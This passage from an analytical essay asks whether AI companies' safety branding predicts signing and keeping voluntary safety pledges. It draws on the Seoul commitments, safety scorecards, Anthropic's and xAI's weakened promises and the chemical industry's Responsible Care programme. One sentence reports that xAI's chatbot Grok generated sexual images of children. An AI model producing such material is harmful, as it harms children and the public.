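Four companies are too few to meet the common scientific standard, which requires a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. The clearest possible result would be two safety-branded companies that both sign and two unbranded ones that do not. There are six ways to pick two signatories from four companies, so chance would produce this result one time in six. The chance of a perfect split falls to one in 20 with three companies in each group, and to one in 70 with four in each. Real companies rarely split perfectly, so a convincing test would need many more than eight.

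It is also unrealistic to assume that the four companies had equal chances of signing. Mistral was in practice the only one that could sign at Seoul, so a company's founding date probably mattered more for that pledge than its views on safety.

### Seven other companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Inflection, Meta, xAI and Cohere all signed the Seoul commitments, but they vary widely in how much their branding emphasises safety. The table's ratings of that emphasis are a judgement. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a company devoted to AI safety. OpenAI and Magic both named safe artificial general intelligence as an aim, and Inflection promoted its assistant, Pi, as kind and safe. Meta, xAI and Cohere have talked about safety but emphasised other things in their branding.

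| Company | Safety brand | Framework by December 2025 | Later changes to its promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Yes | Removed its promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Moderate | Yes | Made some requirements depend on competitors |
| Magic | Moderate | Yes | None known |
| Inflection | Moderate | No | No framework to change |
| Meta | Weak | Yes | Weakened its promise to pause |
| xAI | Weak | Yes | Removed capability thresholds and a firm promise of outside testing |
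| Cohere | Weak | Yes | None known; it never set a condition for halting |

All seven companies signed at Seoul, so we can't learn from them why some companies sign and others don't. The Code of Practice is slightly more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed one chapter and Meta declined, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That fits the prediction that safety-branded companies join more. But Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral, which don't have strong safety brands, also signed the whole Code.

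All twenty Seoul signatories can be used to test whether safety branding predicts keeping the pledge. If only Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic and Inflection count as having at least a moderate safety brand, three of the four branded companies (75 per cent) had published a framework by December 2025, compared with nine of the other sixteen (56 per cent). This difference could easily be chance, because if the twelve publishers had been picked at random, they would have included at least three of the four branded companies about 47 per cent of the time.

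Magic is the best example of a small company whose stated aim and conduct match. It published its policy before it signed, when it had little on the market. According to METR, Magic promised in the policy to develop detailed tests for hacking, automated AI research and self-replication, and possibly for help with biological weapons, before deploying frontier coding models.

Cohere published a safety framework despite its scepticism about extreme risks. The framework covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Cohere explicitly left out radiological and nuclear risks and AI self-replication because it considered the research on them immature. Mensch could likewise have published a framework that set out his own scepticism.

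xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft that had specific capability thresholds and a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. It released Grok 4 in July, and the model's scores on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final version, published in August, no longer had those thresholds. It said only that xAI "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. A company can therefore publish on time and still fail to do what it published.

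### Anthropic's policy change

Anthropic is the best available test of whether a safety mission makes a company keep its pledges. It published the first safety framework and met the Seoul deadline easily. Its May 2025 policy was still a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, as quoted in *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025).

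In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now only considers a pause, and its decision depends partly on competitors. This is hard to reconcile with point IV of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to abandon a model that is too dangerous, with no exception if their rivals continue, but nobody has the authority to rule that Anthropic broke that promise.

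Anthropic removed its commitment to stop even if other developers carried on. That part of its promise would have set it back the most, because a company that stops along with everyone else loses little ground. A reasonable argument for the change is that if only the most careful developer stops, its customers and researchers may go to less careful ones, and the danger remains.

The previous version already had a similar exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because the extra risk it added would be small. Thinking Machines Lab reasons similarly when it compares Inkling with open models that people can already download.

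The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers described the changes as "moving the goalposts". Google DeepMind had already written in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Four companies with very different brands made similar exceptions, which suggests that competition affects whether companies keep a demanding promise more than branding does.

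Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for weakening its commitment, whereas they found other weakened commitments with no clear justification. Anthropic also made its pledge on outside evaluators in September. A safety mission may therefore make a company more willing to make promises and explain its decisions, even if it does not make the company keep the most demanding promise.

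### What the scorecards measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well the sixteen companies that signed the US government's 2023 voluntary commitments had kept them. None of the four startups had signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teaming. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The team counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves by the end of 2024.

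The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a firm commitment more credit than a statement that a company "may consider" something. The median framework scored 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provision from the twelve for each criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another.

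The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded companies in six areas, including test results, governance and real harms. Mistral is the only one of the four startups in the index, because the institute mainly chose companies that had highly capable models on the market in April 2026, while including at least one from each of three continents. Thinking Machines and Reflection had not yet released their first models.

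| Company | Safety brand | White House commitments, per cent (Wang and colleagues) | Framework, per cent (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall score, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | 80 | 34 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Moderate | 83 | 33 | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | Weak | 77 | 20 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Weak | 67 | 21 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Weak | Not scored | 16 | 0.65 |
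| Cohere | Weak | 43 | 8 | Not graded |
| Inflection | Moderate | 37 | No framework | Not graded |
| Magic | Moderate | Not scored | 11 | Not graded |
| Mistral | Minimal | Not scored | No framework | 0.33 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on all three scorecards, which is the best evidence that safety branding goes with better practice. But Magic's framework scored well below the median, and only Apple scored lower than Inflection on the White House commitments. The companies with both a safety brand and high scores are also among the largest AI developers.

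The White House results help to separate the two explanations. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. Within the Forum, Anthropic scored 80 and the other five members averaged 73, a difference of two indicators out of 30. Forum membership was therefore associated with a far larger difference than having a safety brand. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than the eight that signed in September, averaging 69 per cent compared with 45. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were closer to what the early group already did, which supports the argument that pledges require little extra effort from committed companies.

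All three scorecards reward disclosure, though to different degrees. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for good practice that companies kept private, even though the commitments mostly did not require them to publish evidence. Companies could also score points without doing much. Those that made no audio or visual models automatically satisfied the watermarking commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

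Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks and acknowledge that a company might do more or less than it wrote. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for the version of its framework that still included the promise to pause. The Emirati company G42, which has no particular safety brand, came third with 24 per cent. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42 may have known better than most companies what the scorers valued. The researchers suggest that companies behind the frontier may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

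The ranking depends on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker that looks at wider safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. In the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), independent experts similarly describe implementation of the frameworks as sometimes mixed.

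The Future of Life Institute comes closest to scoring conduct, because its experts considered benchmark results and incidents as well as documents. This hurt xAI's score. Its framework was close to the median, but its chatbot, Grok, had reportedly generated sexual images of children on a large scale. The index has its own bias, however, because the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, so companies that disagree with the institute lose credit regardless of how well they test their models.

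Even so, the index is the best evidence on whether Mistral has acted on the pledges it signed. Mistral came last of the nine companies, with failing grades in five areas and a D− in information sharing, the area in which the institute counts signatures. Like METR six months earlier, the institute found no published framework, and Mistral did not answer its survey. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which unlike Mistral never signed the Seoul commitments, both scored higher overall.

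Such a scorecard would probably also give Safe Superintelligence a very low mark. It would deserve that mark for transparency, but the score wouldn't show whether its private safety work was good. Thinking Machines would do better on testing, because it named its testers, and worse on thresholds, because it has none.

### Age, location, revenue and customers

Mistral differs from the other three startups in more than its brand. It is the oldest, the only one headquartered in Europe, the first to release a model and probably the one with the most revenue. Each of these differences perfectly matches which of the four companies signed, so telling which of them matters requires looking at more companies.

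Age matters mainly because a company has to exist before it can sign a pledge, and otherwise it explains little. xAI, founded the same year as Mistral, published a framework, while IBM, which is more than a century old, did not.

Location predicts whether a company kept its pledge better than safety branding does. By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. If the twelve publishers had been picked at random from the twenty signatories, at least nine would have been American about 4 per cent of the time. However, anyone who tests several predictors on the same twenty companies is likely to find one that looks good by chance. The idea of a safety framework also spread first among American laboratories, so the pattern may reflect contact with those laboratories. Location also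 does not explain the startups, since Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection are all American and have published no framework.

Revenue probably helps a company that already wants to comply, because it makes testing and lawyers easier to pay for, and the large American developers score well. But Magic had very little revenue when it published its framework, and Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, had the lowest score on the White House commitments.

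A company that has released a product has something to test and, in Europe, legal duties that make signing the Code useful. Having no product is a good explanation for Safe Superintelligence's absence from the Code, but a weak one for its lack of a framework, given what Magic did. Thinking Machines and Reflection have had more reason to sign since releasing their models, but neither is known to have done so.

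Government customers do not appear to make companies more careful about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral were also pursuing defence work. These six companies range from the top to the bottom of its safety index. Military customers' demands can also conflict with a company's safety promises. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

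Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is the best predictor of whether a company keeps its pledges. All six members had published a framework by December 2025, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. This is partly because companies must have published risk guidelines to join the Forum. Members also develop best practices together, which probably makes compliance easier. An invitation is probably the best predictor of whether a company joins a pledge, because governments chose which companies to approach.

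### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Economists and management researchers have studied voluntary pledges in other industries for much longer. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on health, safety and the environment that its members had to adopt. In its early years, the programme had no outside verification and no real penalty for members that ignored it.

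King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare members with non-members over about a decade, adjusting for each factory's size and sector. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. After joining, members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they cut it more slowly.

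The finding about who joined supports the prediction that companies join pledges because they need to reassure people. The finding about pollution fits Mistral's record after Seoul, since a company can join a pledge that has no penalties and change little. A disaster at one chemical plant hurt the reputation of every chemical company, and a serious AI accident would probably do the same to AI developers, so careful companies have a reason to want careless ones to join.

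The comparison is limited because Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association that also offered lobbying and other services, so some companies may have accepted it in order to join. Governments recruited the Seoul signatories, and a company received little else for signing. Chemical companies were also not usually founded to pursue safety, so the study cannot show how a company like Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence would behave. The researchers had data on thousands of factories, whereas only twenty companies signed at Seoul.

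The most important difference is that King and Lenox could measure what companies did each year, using pollution data that the law required both members and non-members to report. Nobody has comparable data for AI developers. The incident reports that California now requires are a small start, but Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection probably do not have to file them yet.
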